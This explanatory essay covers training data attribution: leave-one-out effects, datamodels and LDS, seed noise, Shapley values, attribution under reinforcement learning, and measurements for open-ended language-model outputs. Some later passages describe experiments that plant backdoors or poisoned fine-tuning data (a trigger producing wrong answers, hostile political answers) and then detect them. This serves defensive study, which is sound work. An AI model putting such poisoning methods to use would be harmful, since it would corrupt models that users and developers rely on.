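# Attributing open-ended model outputs to training data without retraining

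## What does it mean to say that a training example influenced an output?

Training data attribution means estimating how much each training example contributed to something the trained model does, such as writing a particular paragraph or drawing a particular image. An engineer may use these estimates to find the mislabelled or poisoned examples that caused a fault, while a record company may want to know which of its songs contributed to a generated one. *A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu et al., 2025) traces the current line of work to 2017, when Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought the influence function, a tool from robust statistics, into deep learning.

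"Contributed" is ambiguous. Most of the literature uses a counterfactual definition, in which an example contributed to an output if a model trained without that example would have behaved differently. Stating this precisely requires some notation and a little background on training.

### What training does with an example

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. A program produces an answer by drawing one token from those probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

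Training adjusts the parameters so that real text becomes probable. At each position in a training document, the program looks up the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss at that position is minus the logarithm of that probability: a token with probability 0.5 costs about 0.7, one with probability 0.01 about 4.6. The document's loss is the average over its tokens. The program then computes the gradient of the loss, a list with one entry per parameter, where each entry is the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter rises. Since the aim is a lower loss, every parameter moves a small step against its entry:

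new parameters = old parameters − learning rate × gradient

The program repeats this for one small batch of examples after another. An example changes the model directly only at the steps where its gradient enters the sum, but each later step starts from the model that the earlier steps produced. By the end of the run, the contributions are thoroughly mixed, and the finished model contains no record of which document each part came from.

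Developers usually train a model in two stages. Pretraining is the long first run over a huge general corpus. Fine-tuning continues from the pretrained parameters on a much smaller, more carefully chosen set, such as questions with good answers. This complicates attribution because a fine-tuned model's correct answer could come from either stage. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem by fine-tuning a language model on made-up functions and sorting rules. These were absent from pretraining, so the fine-tuning documents were the only possible source of a right answer. A real fact, such as Marie Curie's birthplace, is harder to trace because dozens of differently worded articles may state it.

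Diffusion models, which generate images, have a different loss but learn by the same kind of step. The training program adds random noise to an image and adjusts the parameters so that the model better predicts that noise. To generate an image, a program starts from pure noise and gradually removes the noise the model predicts.

### From data weights to a single number

A convenient notation comes from Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*. Every example in the training set gets a weight, a number that multiplies its loss during training, and w is the list of all the weights. A weight of 1 is ordinary training and a weight of 2 makes the example count double. A weight of 0 removes it, because its gradient then adds nothing to any step. The training algorithm A turns the weights into a finished model, A(w). Everything about training apart from the weights belongs to A, including the learning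 rate and the model's architecture. Last comes the measurement φ, which turns a finished model into one number, for example its loss on a certain sentence. Put together,

f(w) = φ(A(w))

so f goes straight from a choice of data to a number. In practice A also involves random choices, and two runs on the same data can give different values of f, but for the definitions it does no harm to treat A as fixed. The output under study, known as the query, enters only through φ. For a classifier a sensible φ is near at hand (how strongly the model favours the right label), whereas for an essay or an image somebody has to choose one.

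For example, suppose the training data are the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10, and training takes their weighted mean, so the model is a single parameter. With all four weights at 1, A(w) is 16 ÷ 4 = 4. If φ returns that parameter, f(w) is also 4. Setting the weight of the 10 to zero and retraining gives the mean of 1, 2 and 3, which is 2.

The leave-one-out effect of an example is this kind of difference, f with the example's weight at 0 minus f with every weight at 1. For the 10, it is 2 − 4 = −2. Removing the 1 raises the mean to 5, an effect of +1, and the effects for the 2 and the 3 are +2/3 and +1/3. Authors commonly flip the sign to get an influence score, so that a positive score marks an example that raises the measurement. With the sign flipped, the 10 scores +2.

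Researchers can apply the definition directly to small language models. *LoRIF* (2026), a paper on scaling attribution to large corpora, describes such a test on GPT2-small. The researchers chose 50 training examples in advance. For each of 50 settings of the random choices, they trained one model on the full training set and 50 models that each left out one of the examples. Measuring the effects of 50 examples therefore took 2,550 training runs.

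A group effect is the same difference with several weights set to 0. It need not equal the sum of the single effects. Removing the 3 and the 10 together leaves a mean of 1.5, an effect of −2.5, while their separate effects add up to only −1⅔. This is because removing the 3 raises the mean when the 10 is present but lowers it when the 10 is gone. People often care about the influence of groups. *GUDA* (2026), which presents an attribution method for diffusion models, defines the influence of a whole class of images or an artistic style by comparing the full model with one trained without that group.

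An example's influence depends on the measurement φ as well as on the data. Suppose φ is instead the squared distance between the model and some test value, which serves as a loss. For a test value of 2, removing the 10 cuts the loss from 4 to 0, so the 10 was harmful. For a test value of 5, removing the same example raises the loss from 1 to 9, so the 10 was helpful.

In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue that an influence has no definite value until somebody specifies the behaviour, the change to the data, and the process that turns that change into a new model. They tested this on a simple classifier of clothing pictures. Switching the measurement from the loss to the classifier's raw score for a label (its logit) produced a significantly different ranking of the training examples. Removing examples and giving them extra weight also produced rankings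 that diverged. They computed these effects exactly, so approximation error cannot explain the disagreement. When two attribution methods rank the same examples differently, then, both may be accurate estimates of different quantities.

Researchers also disagree about whether the definition of influence should involve retraining. *Prototype Language Models* (2026) calls retraining an important target but not the only ground truth. It proposes finding internal components of the trained model that a training example and an output share, then intervening on those components and observing the effect. This seems a fair way to explain one existing model. It does not establish what leaving out the data would have done, because retraining can also change the representations that feed those components, as the paper acknowledges. For someone who wants to know whether a poisoned file caused a fault,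 or whether a song made a difference, the right question seems to be what the model would have done if trained without that data.

### Causes, supporting documents and passages in the prompt

The word "attribution" has other uses in machine learning that are easily confused with this one. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) calls the term overloaded and separates contributive attribution, which looks for training sources that caused an output, from corroborative attribution, which looks for sources that support it.

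In their running example, a model gives the Moon's diameter as 3,475 kilometres. A NASA page with that figure corroborates the answer whether or not the model trained on the page. An established test for corroboration is whether a reader would accept the sentence "according to this source, the diameter is 3,475 kilometres". A person can apply this test by comparing the source with the answer, without retraining the model.

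A training example can influence an output without supporting what the output says. Worledge and colleagues warn that attribution methods can flag training sources whose content has no bearing on the output. Conversely, a page that states a fact may have made no difference to the model, because many other pages state it too. Deng and colleagues describe a retraining experiment from *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) that shows this mismatch. Retraining without the documents that the attribution method had picked out for certain facts did more damage than retraining without the documents that stated those facts. Deng and colleagues add that the mismatch appears to shrink in more capable models, so it may partly reflect how small models learn.

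Resemblance is even weaker evidence of influence. In some of their training sets, Yu and colleagues added documents that copied the format of the test questions but concerned functions that none of the questions asked about. The model could not have learned a right answer from those documents, however much they looked like the questions.

When a chatbot answers from news articles that someone has pasted into the prompt, one may also want to know which sentences the answer depended on. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) names this problem context attribution. The method deletes sentences from the supplied text and measures how far the probability of the original answer falls. This test is causal as well. If the model has misread a sentence and answered wrongly, nothing in the articles supports the answer, but the test can still find the misread sentence. Unlike training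 data attribution, context attribution leaves the parameters unchanged, so each test takes one pass through the model instead of a training run. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) approaches the same problem by fine-tuning a model to end its answers with a line naming the supplied information it relied on, using target lines written from measured influence.

A complete account of where an answer came from might need all of these. The survey *Large Language Model Sourcing* (Pang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) therefore puts training data and external data (prompts and retrieved documents) in separate branches. Training data attribution covers only causes in the training set, and from here on "attribution" alone means training data attribution.

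### Surrogates for retraining

Attributing an output by evaluating f directly requires a full training run for each choice of data weights w, which takes too much compute for a large model. Researchers therefore look for a surrogate, a function that is fast to compute and approximates f(w).

Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, gave the idea a simple form. They treated "train on this subset, then evaluate" as a black box and fitted an easy function to its inputs and outputs. The function takes no account of what the examples contain, only of which ones are in the subset. In the version they tested it is a plain sum:

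predicted measurement = constant + sum of the scores of the examples in the subset

To fit the scores, they trained 300,000 small image classifiers, each on a random half of CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 training images. On fresh random subsets, the correlation between the predicted and actual average outputs was above 0.99. Addition works surprisingly well, given how thoroughly training mixes examples together. But this surrogate is fast only after the 300,000 models have been trained, and Park and colleagues treat it as a kind of oracle, accurate but usually too compute-intensive to use. Surrogates that need less compute take their scores from one or a few trained models. The great majority keep the additive form, in which a group's importance is the sum of its members' scores.

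Additivity lets us check a surrogate directly. Adding up the influence scores for any subset of the data gives a prediction, which we can test by training on that subset. Park and colleagues turned this check into a standard measure, the linear datamodeling score (LDS). For one query, it works as follows.

1. Draw a number of random subsets of the training set, all of the same size.
2. Train a model on each subset and take the measurement φ. These are the actual values.
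3. For each subset, add up the influence scores of the examples in it. These are the predicted values.
4. Rank the subsets by predicted value and again by actual value, and compute the Spearman correlation between the two rankings.

A method's score is the average over many queries. An LDS of 1 means that the surrogate ranked every set of retrained models correctly, while random scores would give an LDS of 0. Park and colleagues found that 100 to 500 retrained models give a stable estimate, so evaluating a method still requires a lot of retraining, even if the method itself is designed to avoid it.

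Five retrained models are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the surrogate ranks them 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and their actual ranks turn out to be 2, 1, 3, 5, 4. The differences in rank are 1, 1, 0, 1 and 1, ignoring signs, and their squares add up to 4. With m models and no ties, the Spearman correlation is

1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) ÷ (m × (m² − 1))

which here is 1 − 24 ÷ 120 = 0.8. Two swaps between neighbours cost a fifth of the score.

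Ranks leave out size, and the example of the four numbers shows how much that can hide. The numbers have influence scores of −1, −2/3, −1/3 and +2, and the constant is the full mean, 4. There are only six ways to keep two of the four numbers, so we can try them all instead of sampling.

| Numbers kept | Predicted mean | Actual mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 2.33 | 1.5 |
| 1 and 3 | 2.67 | 2.0 |
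| 2 and 3 | 3.00 | 2.5 |
| 1 and 10 | 5.00 | 5.5 |
| 2 and 10 | 5.33 | 6.0 |
| 3 and 10 | 5.67 | 6.5 |

The predictions are in the right order, so the LDS is a perfect 1, but each predicted shift away from 4 is a third too small. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) found a similar pattern with real datasets. In *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, they compared predicted and actual effects for many kinds of groups, and the two correlated surprisingly well even where the predictions were far off in size. Their theoretical analysis doesn't guarantee that this holds in general. The order may be enough for an engineer who wants a list of suspicious examples to inspect, but anyone who wants to pay contributors in proportion to their influence also needs the sizes.

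## Why not retrain the model without the example and compare?

Directly measuring the leave-one-out effect of one suspect document takes only two training runs. Searching for the documents behind an output takes far more, because nobody knows in advance which ones to remove. A corpus of a billion documents would require a billion runs that each leave out one document, plus one run on the full corpus. Even if each run took one second, doing them one after another would take almost 32 years. Even then, the runs might not reveal much, because a difference between two trained models may not come from the missing document.

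### The number of runs

One run per document is also too few, because training is partly random and a single comparison can mislead. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, calculated how many runs are needed. They defined a training image's influence on a test image as the change in the probability that a classifier labels the test image correctly when the training image is included. Estimating that change with a standard deviation of σ takes on the order of 1/σ² runs for each image left out, or n/σ² for n images. With 50,000 images and a σ of 0.1, that is 5 million runs.

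Feldman and Zhang avoided retraining once per image by leaving out many images at once. On CIFAR-100, a standard set of small photographs, they trained 4,000 classifiers, each on a random 70% of the training images. Any one image is therefore in about 2,800 of the training sets and absent from about 1,200. They estimated its influence on a test image by taking the success rate on that test image of the models trained with it and subtracting the success rate of the models trained without it. The other images are included at random in both groups, so their effects tend to cancel. Every model contributes to the estimate for every image, so the number of runs no longer grows with the size of the training set. Their error bound implies a typical error of at most about 0.035 for 4,000 runs.

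Datamodels also use random subsets, but a regression estimates all the scores together. Ilyas and colleagues chose the 50,000 scores that minimise the squared gap between predicted and actual measurements plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the scores' absolute values. The penalty pushes most scores to zero, on the assumption that any one prediction depends on few of the training images. Without the penalty, a fit to 300,000 models predicted the results for new subsets less accurately than a penalised fit to 10,000 models.

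Each of these classifiers took 17 seconds to train on one A100, a graphics processor for data centres, so all 300,000 took about 59 days of processor time. That is manageable, and the same models could be used for every test image. But if each run took a day, as it might for a fairly small language model, 300,000 runs would add up to more than 800 years. Using more machines would shorten the wait but not reduce the total computation.

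Feldman and Zhang's method looks more hopeful because the number of runs it needs depends on the precision wanted, not on the size of the corpus. But one document among a billion usually changes the model much less than one image among 50,000, so the estimate has to be correspondingly more precise, and making it ten times more precise takes a hundred times as many runs. The method also measures an image's effect on models trained on only 70% of the data. Larger subsets would bring the estimate closer to the true leave-one-out effect, but they would leave fewer models trained without a given image to compare against.

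Feldman and Zhang tried a version that needs less compute. They trained the network once on all the data, then retrained only its last layer on each subset. This completely failed to detect memorised examples (those the model labels correctly only because it trained on them) and gave much worse influence estimates. Apparently most of the memorising happens in the earlier layers, which this method doesn't retrain.

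### Noise from the seed

Training starts with random parameters and shuffled data, both determined by a number called the seed. If we train two models with different seeds and leave a document out of one model's training data, the models will differ because of both the seed and the missing document.

Ilyas and Engstrom split the error of any attribution method accordingly. Suppose a method predicts the measurement for some choice of training data, and we compare the prediction with the results of many runs on that data. Then

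average of (prediction − result)² = (prediction − average result)² + variance of the results

The first term on the right is reducible, since a better method can bring its prediction closer to the average. The variance is irreducible because it comes from the seeds alone, and no function of the data can predict their effect. For example, if the results average 2.000 with a standard deviation of 0.010 and the method predicts 2.003, the reducible error is 0.000009 and the irreducible error is 0.0001. A perfect method would therefore remove only about 8% of the total error.

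This also limits how high scores like the LDS can go. If average results vary as much between subsets as individual results vary between seeds on the same subset, even perfect predictions of the averages have a Pearson correlation of only about 0.71 with single runs. Ilyas and colleagues got past this limit in Datamodels by comparing their predictions with averages over 100 models for each subset.

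The effect of one example can easily be far smaller than the noise. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose the seeds give the measurement a standard deviation of 0.01, and removing a certain document changes its average by 0.0001. We train N models with the document and N without, all with independent seeds, and subtract the two averages. The standard error of that difference is

0.01 × √(2/N)

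A common minimum for taking a result seriously is an effect of two standard errors. Here that requires a standard error of 0.00005, which means 2/N = 0.000025 and N = 80,000. Testing one document would therefore take 160,000 runs, and even then the estimate would fall below two standard errors about half the time.

Using the same seeds with and without the example helps if the paired results are correlated. With a correlation of 0.9, for instance, 8,000 runs per side would be enough. Removing many documents at once helps much more. If a hundred documents each have an effect of 0.0001 and the effects add up, removing all of them changes the average by 0.01, and 8 runs per side are enough. This is one reason researchers often test their attribution methods on groups of documents.

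Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, tested whether the change in a test image's loss from removing one training image is distinguishable from noise. They tested every pair of training and test images, which required tiny training sets of 150 handwritten digits in one experiment and 500 CIFAR-10 images in another. For each pair, they trained a small network from ten random starting points, with and without the training image, and used the last five saved versions of each run. The average p-value was 0.33 for the digits and 0.69 for the CIFAR-10 images. A well-calibrated test averages 0.5 when there is no effect, so the typical CIFAR-10 training image had no detectable influence on the typical test image.

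When Nguyen and colleagues kept one starting point and varied only the order of the data, the average p-value dropped to 0.025 for the digits but was still 0.49 for CIFAR-10. They found a clear, stable effect in only a few pairs, and they advise trusting attribution only for such pairs. One image in 150 is a much larger share of the data than one document in a billion, so I expect the effect of a single document in a large corpus to be even harder to detect, unless that document is the only source of something.

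### One model, or all the models training could have produced

Ilyas and Engstrom remove the noise by fixing every random choice, including the starting parameters and the order of the data, so that the same weights on the examples always give the same model. They call this single-model attribution. It reduces the irreducible error to zero, so there is a definite answer to how a particular model would have turned out if the document had been given no weight while the other weights and all the random choices stayed the same.

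That is the natural question about a model already in use, such as one that has just produced something harmful. But the answer holds for only one seed, and a ranking of examples computed for one seed may not hold for another. A developer deciding what to leave out of the next model's training data needs to know the average effect across seeds, because that model will have a new seed. Ilyas and Engstrom point out that perfect single-model predictions would also provide this, since one can average them over many seeds. The individual effects can't be recovered from the average alone. For example, if a document raises the measurement by 3 under one seed and lowers it by 1 under another, its average effect is +1, but other pairs of effects have the same average.

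Another reply is to treat the randomness as part of what the data determine. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) regards each training run as one draw from a distribution of possible models. An example's influence is then the difference between the distributions of measurements with and without it. Researchers still have to choose how to express that difference, whether as the shift in the mean (the usual average effect), the change in the variance, or the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one distribution has to move to become the other.

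The training point with the largest effect on the average prediction can differ from the one with the largest effect on the distribution of predictions across training runs. This happened in a small artificial regression problem, where removing the point that most affected the distribution barely changed the average prediction but made predictions vary much more between runs. On handwritten digits, the researchers identified images whose removal should make the results less variable, and retraining confirmed it. A developer who wants repeatable training could use this method to find such images, which could not have been identified from the average effect alone.

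Mlodozeniec and colleagues also use the distributional view to defend attribution methods against the earlier finding that influence functions predict leave-one-out retraining badly. They argue that a method may capture the shift in the distribution quite well and still correlate poorly with a handful of noisy runs. This is plausible given the arithmetic above, but their experiments are small (the digits and a table of concrete-strength data), so it is unclear how much of the poor record in large models is due to noise. The distributional view also cannot show how a document affected one particular model.

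A related proposal, *F-INE* (Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues, 2025), defines an example's influence, which it calls f-influence, by how well the best possible guesser could tell whether a model was trained with the example. Someone trains a model either with or without the example and shows the guesser the measurement. The guesser can err by answering "without" when the example was there or "with" when it was not. A curve describes the best guesser's performance in full, giving the lowest possible rate of one error for each tolerated rate of the other.

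Comparing examples requires a curve rather than a single average, because which example is better to remove can depend on how many models a developer will train. Suppose that removing one example always raises accuracy by 0.1%, while removing another raises it by 1% in one run out of ten and has no effect in the rest. The average gain is the same. A developer who will retrain once should remove the first example for its certain gain, but one who will train ten models and keep the best should remove the second, since the chance of getting the 1% gain at least once is 65%.

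Panda and colleagues argue that in practice a single number, μ, is usually enough. Training consists of many similar steps, and they prove that in the limit the guessing game becomes as hard as telling apart two bell curves of the same width whose centres lie μ standard deviations apart. In the illustration with a noise of 0.01 and an effect of 0.0001, μ is 0.01 if the noise is bell-shaped, and the best guesser would be right 50.2% of the time. However, the limit may not hold for data like the example that matters in one run out of ten, which is the kind of data that made the curve necessary.

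Measuring μ directly would take hundreds of runs with and without the example. F-INE avoids these runs by comparing gradients from batches with and without the example at many points during training. It therefore uses variation between the steps of a run as a stand-in for variation between seeds. In a test on Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, Panda and colleagues added 50 instructions with answers hostile to Joe Biden to a fine-tuning set. F-INE placed over 60% of the planted examples in the top fifth of its ranking, compared with 44% for LESS, a method that averages similar gradient comparisons. Its scores also varied less between three training runs. Finding planted data is useful, but this test doesn't check whether the scores predict the size of any change.

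### Near-copies and examples that work together

Unlimited runs would remove the noise, but an example's effect would still depend on what else is in the training set. Suppose ten near-copies of an article state a fact, and the model learns the fact if it sees at least one of them. Removing any one copy changes nothing because nine remain, so every copy has a leave-one-out effect of zero. Yet removing all ten would prevent the model from learning the fact.

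The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff, instead credits each example with the change it makes when added to the training set, averaged over all possible orders of adding the examples one at a time. Here the first copy added gets a credit of 1 and the others get 0. Each copy comes first in a tenth of the orders, so each has a Shapley value of 0.1, and the ten values add up to the whole effect.

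Feldman and Zhang describe their own estimate, when computed on random halves of the data, as closely related to the Shapley value. With near-copies the two come far apart. A copy makes a difference to a random half only if that half contains none of the other nine, which happens about once in 512 times. The Shapley value is larger because it gives equal weight to training sets of every size, including very small ones where the other copies are probably absent. A datamodel, whose scores also come from random subsets, has the same difficulty:

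| How the copies are scored | Score of each copy | Sum of the ten scores |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0 |
| Random subsets, half of the data | 0.002 | 0.02 |
| Random subsets, a tenth of the data | 0.39 | 3.9 |
| Shapley value | 0.1 | 1 |

The true effect of removing all ten copies is 1. The scores from random halves predict almost none of it, and the scores from random tenths predict nearly four times that. This failure would barely lower the LDS on random halves, because only about one in a thousand random halves lacks all ten copies. A surrogate can therefore do well on random subsets and still be wrong about the removal someone cares about.

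The problem may be less severe with real data. Ilyas and colleagues tested their datamodels by removing between 10 and 1,280 CIFAR-10 training images chosen for their connection to a test image. The predicted and actual effects had a Spearman correlation of 0.98, even though the scores came from random halves of the training set. But they also found that scores fitted on different subset sizes were better at predicting different kinds of removal, as one would expect if redundancy varies from image to image.

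The same team used the scores to look for the smallest set of training images that a correct prediction depends on. For about half of the 300 test images, removing 250 or fewer training images, at most 0.5% of the training set, made newly trained classifiers get the test image wrong on average. For a fifth of the test images, removing fewer than 40 was enough. The best competing method had to remove over 600 to overturn the predictions for that same fifth, so the choice of images mattered a great deal.

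A single training example sometimes matters on its own. In ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs, Feldman and Zhang found 1,462 test images, about 3% of the test set, whose chance of being labelled correctly rose by an estimated 15 percentage points or more when a particular memorised image of the same class was in the training set. For 1,298 of them, only one memorised image had an effect this large. The paired images mostly looked alike, and the memorised ones tended to be unusual for their class. Leave-one-out effects are informative in such cases because no other training image can make up for the missing one.

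Examples can also depend on each other. If the model can answer a question only after training on two documents, removing either one makes it fail. Each document then has a leave-one-out effect of 1, so the effects add up to 2, even though removing both documents lowers the score by only 1. The Shapley value gives each document one half.

This makes the Shapley value attractive for sharing out payments, but it does not predict what happens when data are removed. The values for five of the ten copies add up to half the measurement, which suggests that removing those five would halve it, but removing them would change nothing. The Shapley value also rewards duplication, since a publisher who supplied nine of the ten copies would get nine tenths of the credit. An exact calculation requires the measurement for every possible subset, which means 1,024 training runs for ten examples and over a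 billion for thirty. Sampling reduces the number of runs, but Park and colleagues count even sampled Shapley values among the methods that require too much computation at large scale.

### When the model shapes its own training data

In reinforcement learning, unlike in the cases so far, removing an example also changes the training data that comes after it. The language model writes answers, a program or another model scores them, and an update makes high-scoring answers more likely. The updated model then writes the next batch of answers. Removing one early answer therefore changes the model, which then writes different answers for later training.

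*Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (Rege, 2026) distinguishes two counterfactuals. In a replay, we cancel one update and continue training the altered model on exactly the data that the original run collected. In an intervention, we cancel the update and let the altered model collect new data from that point on. With a fixed training set, the two give the same result, so attribution methods designed for fixed sets need not distinguish them.

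A learner choosing between two levers shows the gap. The left lever always gives a reward of 1, the right lever gives nothing, and the learner starts by choosing left with probability 0.5. Whenever a lever gives a reward, the learner raises its log-odds of choosing that lever, log(p/(1 − p)), by 0.5/p, where p is the probability of choosing it before the update. This is a version of the update rule in Rege's paper, with numbers picked for convenience. In the original run, the learner pulls left twice, and the probability of choosing left rises from 0.50 to 0.73 to 0.84.

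If we cancel the first update in a replay, the learner still pulls left in the second round, because the record contains that pull, and it ends at 0.73. The first pull then seems to have contributed 0.84 − 0.73 = 0.11. In an intervention, the learner chooses its second pull. With the first update, it pulls left 73% of the time and ends at 0.81 on average. Without that update, it pulls left half the time and ends at 0.62 on average. The contribution is now about 0.20, larger than in the replay because the first pull also made a second rewarding pull more likely. Rege gives a case in which the contributions measured by replay and intervention have opposite signs, so an experience that appears harmful in a replay was helpful, or the reverse.

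More replays do not solve this problem in general. Rege proves that knowing the result of replaying every possible continuation, and how likely each one was in the original run, can still be insufficient to work out the effect of an intervention. The replays don't show how the altered learner would have changed the data it met. If the learner affects later data only through its own choices, and the probabilities of those choices are known, the record can be enough. One multiplies the weight of each recorded continuation by its probability under the altered learner divided by its probability under the original. In the example, a second pull to the left would count 0.50 ÷ 0.73 = 0.68 times. This works only if the original learner had some chance of making every choice that the altered one might make. It fails if the learner also changes its surroundings in unknown ways, for example by affecting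 which users come back.

The paper is theoretical, and its examples are small problems of this kind rather than language models. According to Rege, most existing methods for reinforcement learning either hold the later data fixed or track the effects for only a short part of training. These methods may still be good approximations, but to check one against a full intervention, the altered model must generate new data, and each new set of answers adds more randomness to average over.

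## What can be measured when the output is open-ended?

A classifier that sorts photographs into ten classes computes a score, or logit, for each class. To find out why it labelled a photograph "dog", a researcher can retrain it on changed data and see whether the logit for "dog" goes up or down. A language model writing an essay has an astronomically large number of possible outputs, and it computes no score for the things a reader is likely to ask about, such as the essay's argument, its tone or a false claim in the third paragraph.

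The model assigns only a tiny probability to the exact text of a response. If a response has 200 tokens and the geometric mean of their probabilities is 0.3, the whole response has a probability of 0.3²⁰⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁰⁵. Even a trillion more answers from the same model would almost certainly not include it. "Would the model have written this without the document?" is therefore the wrong test, because the answer is no whichever document is removed, and even when none is. Always taking the most probable token makes the output repeatable, but then almost any retraining may flip one close choice early on, after which the texts diverge.

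Changes in the probability are still informative. If removing some documents lowered the geometric mean from 0.30 to 0.29, the text would become about 880 times less probable, and its log-probability would fall from −240.8 to −247.6. Both probabilities are negligible, but the difference of 6.8 in log-probability is easy to compute.

### Whole responses, spans and differences

The usual measurement is the log-probability of the whole response, which is the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities. This is the training loss with the sign flipped and without the averaging, so its gradient is easy to compute. But it applies to only one wording, so if retraining makes the model prefer a paraphrase, the log-probability falls even though a reader would notice no change. A false date in a 200-token answer also supplies only one of the 200 terms in the sum.

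A researcher interested only in a date within the output can measure the log-probability of just the date's tokens, given the text before them. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) similarly measures the log-probability of the correct final answer, among 31 candidates, for a model that works through two intermediate steps first. Each retrained model writes its own intermediate steps, so a training example can affect the answer through them. If the retrained models had been given the original steps instead, the measurement would have covered only the last stage.

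The choice of tokens can matter more than the choice of attribution method. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model, on school science questions with answers and written explanations. They poisoned some of the examples so that a trigger led to a particular wrong answer, but only in certain contexts. They then looked for the poisoned examples with four gradient-based methods and four measurements. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 if every poisoned example ranks above all the others and was about 0.1 for a random ranking.

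| Measurement | GradSim | TracIn | TRAK | LESS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on the whole response | 0.09 | 0.48 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Loss on the explanation | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Logit of the answer | 0.22 | 0.87 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| Answer's lead over its closest rival | 0.18 | 0.78 | 0.18 | 0.21 |

TracIn, which compares gradients at several training checkpoints and adds up the results, found most of the poisoned data when the measurement was based on the answer, but did no better than chance when it was based on the explanation. Removing the top 10% of the answer-based ranking cut the attack's success rate from 80.9% to about 5%. The other methods did poorly with every measurement, so choosing a good measurement is not enough.

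In a separate test, the corrupted examples had explanations that did not match their questions, and the order of the two measurements reversed. GradSim, a single comparison between gradients, scored 0.60 with the loss on the explanation and 0.24 with the answer's lead. The measurement has to cover the tokens in which the behaviour appears. These are easy to identify in a multiple-choice answer, but in an essay somebody has to decide which words express the argument.

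Comparing a measurement with a baseline that ignores the behaviour can also show whether the measurement adds anything. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) planted a behaviour in a small language model during reinforcement learning and tried to find the training steps that had taught it. Ranking the steps by gradient size alone did 4.2 to 4.5 times better than chance, and matched or beat the best targeted method on two of three seeds. The only signal that held on all three came from comparing the gradient of the trigger's own tokens with a target built from places where the behaviour occurred.

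A further option is to compare two responses y and y′ to the same prompt x:

φ = log p(y | x) − log p(y′ | x)

If a response says that Marie Curie was born in Warsaw and an alternative differs only in its last word, Paris, the terms for the shared words cancel in the difference between their log probabilities. With probabilities of 0.6 for Warsaw and 0.2 for Paris, the difference is log 3, or about 1.1. Pairs that differ in a single word also make good tests of attribution methods. Other alternatives can isolate other features, such as tone, which one could study by comparing a response with a plain version of the same content.

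The difference leaves out whatever affects both responses equally. A document that taught the model to mention birthplaces at all might raise both probabilities by the same factor and so get a score of zero. The score also depends on the alternative response, which a researcher can choose badly.

### Tokens that the model already predicts well

Log-probability has another defect, which is that it gives little weight to tokens the model is sure of. Let z be the logit of the token that actually comes next, and let S be the sum of e^logit over all the other tokens. Then

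p = e^z ÷ (e^z + S)

−log p = −z + log(e^z + S)

and the derivative of −log p with respect to z is −1 + p, or −(1 − p). Its size is 0.5 for a token with probability 0.5 but only 0.01 for one with probability 0.99. The log-odds are

log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = z − log S

so the negative log-odds have a derivative of exactly −1 however confident the model is. For any other token i, the two derivatives are p_i and p_i ÷ (1 − p), which differ by the same factor. The chain rule carries that factor through to every parameter:

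gradient of −log p = (1 − p) × gradient of −log(p ÷ (1 − p))

When the gradients of many tokens are added together, the factor of one minus the token's probability affects how much each token counts. Suppose the model gives "Warsaw" a probability of 99% but gives an earlier adjective only 20%. With log-probability, the adjective gets 80 times the weight of "Warsaw" if their log-odds gradients are about equally large. The attribution scores would then mostly reflect the sources of the adjective. For a query with a single answer token, the factor is the same for every training document, so it cannot change their ranking.

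Yu and colleagues applied this idea to the training documents. A gradient-based method compares the query's gradient with the document's, which is an average over the document's tokens, most of which have nothing to do with the query. They used log-odds gradients for each token and scored a document by only its highest-scoring tokens, typically the top ten.

They tested both changes on their Controlled Attribution Benchmark (CATT), which uses the made-up functions and sorting rules. In the function task, each fact gives a new function token a constant output, so that f2, for example, returns v2 for every input. Another language model wrote up to 50 documents for each fact, in seven genres such as tutorials and test files. The queries had the form "The output of f2(67) is", and the documents never used that phrase or the inputs reserved for queries. The look-alike distractor documents even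 ended in the right answer token. In the sorting task, one of an object's four properties decides whether it goes to the Cedar or Birch queue, and the queries used nouns and property combinations absent from training.

The researchers varied the number of facts, the number of documents per fact and the presence of distractors one at a time, and fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on each version of the data with three seeds. If N documents teach a fact, the score is the share of them that a method places in its top N.

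With the usual loss and averaging, TRAK's score on the function task fell from about 0.9 with one document per fact to below 0.1 with 50. EK-FAC, which corrects gradient comparisons for the curvature of the loss, fell from 0.70 to 0.45. Distractors brought TRAK's score close to zero. On the sorting task, no gradient-based method scored above 0.32.

The simplest method, a plain inner product of gradients, scored 0.01 in one setting with distractors. Keeping only the top ten tokens raised the score to 0.30, switching to log-odds alone raised it to 0.35, and doing both raised it to 1.00. Across six methods, using both changes added 35 to 72 percentage points on average. In one document about a sorting rule, the usual loss gave the highest scores to the names of the items, while log-odds gave them to the words for the outcome. The document moved from rank 1,499 out of 1,500 to rank 12.

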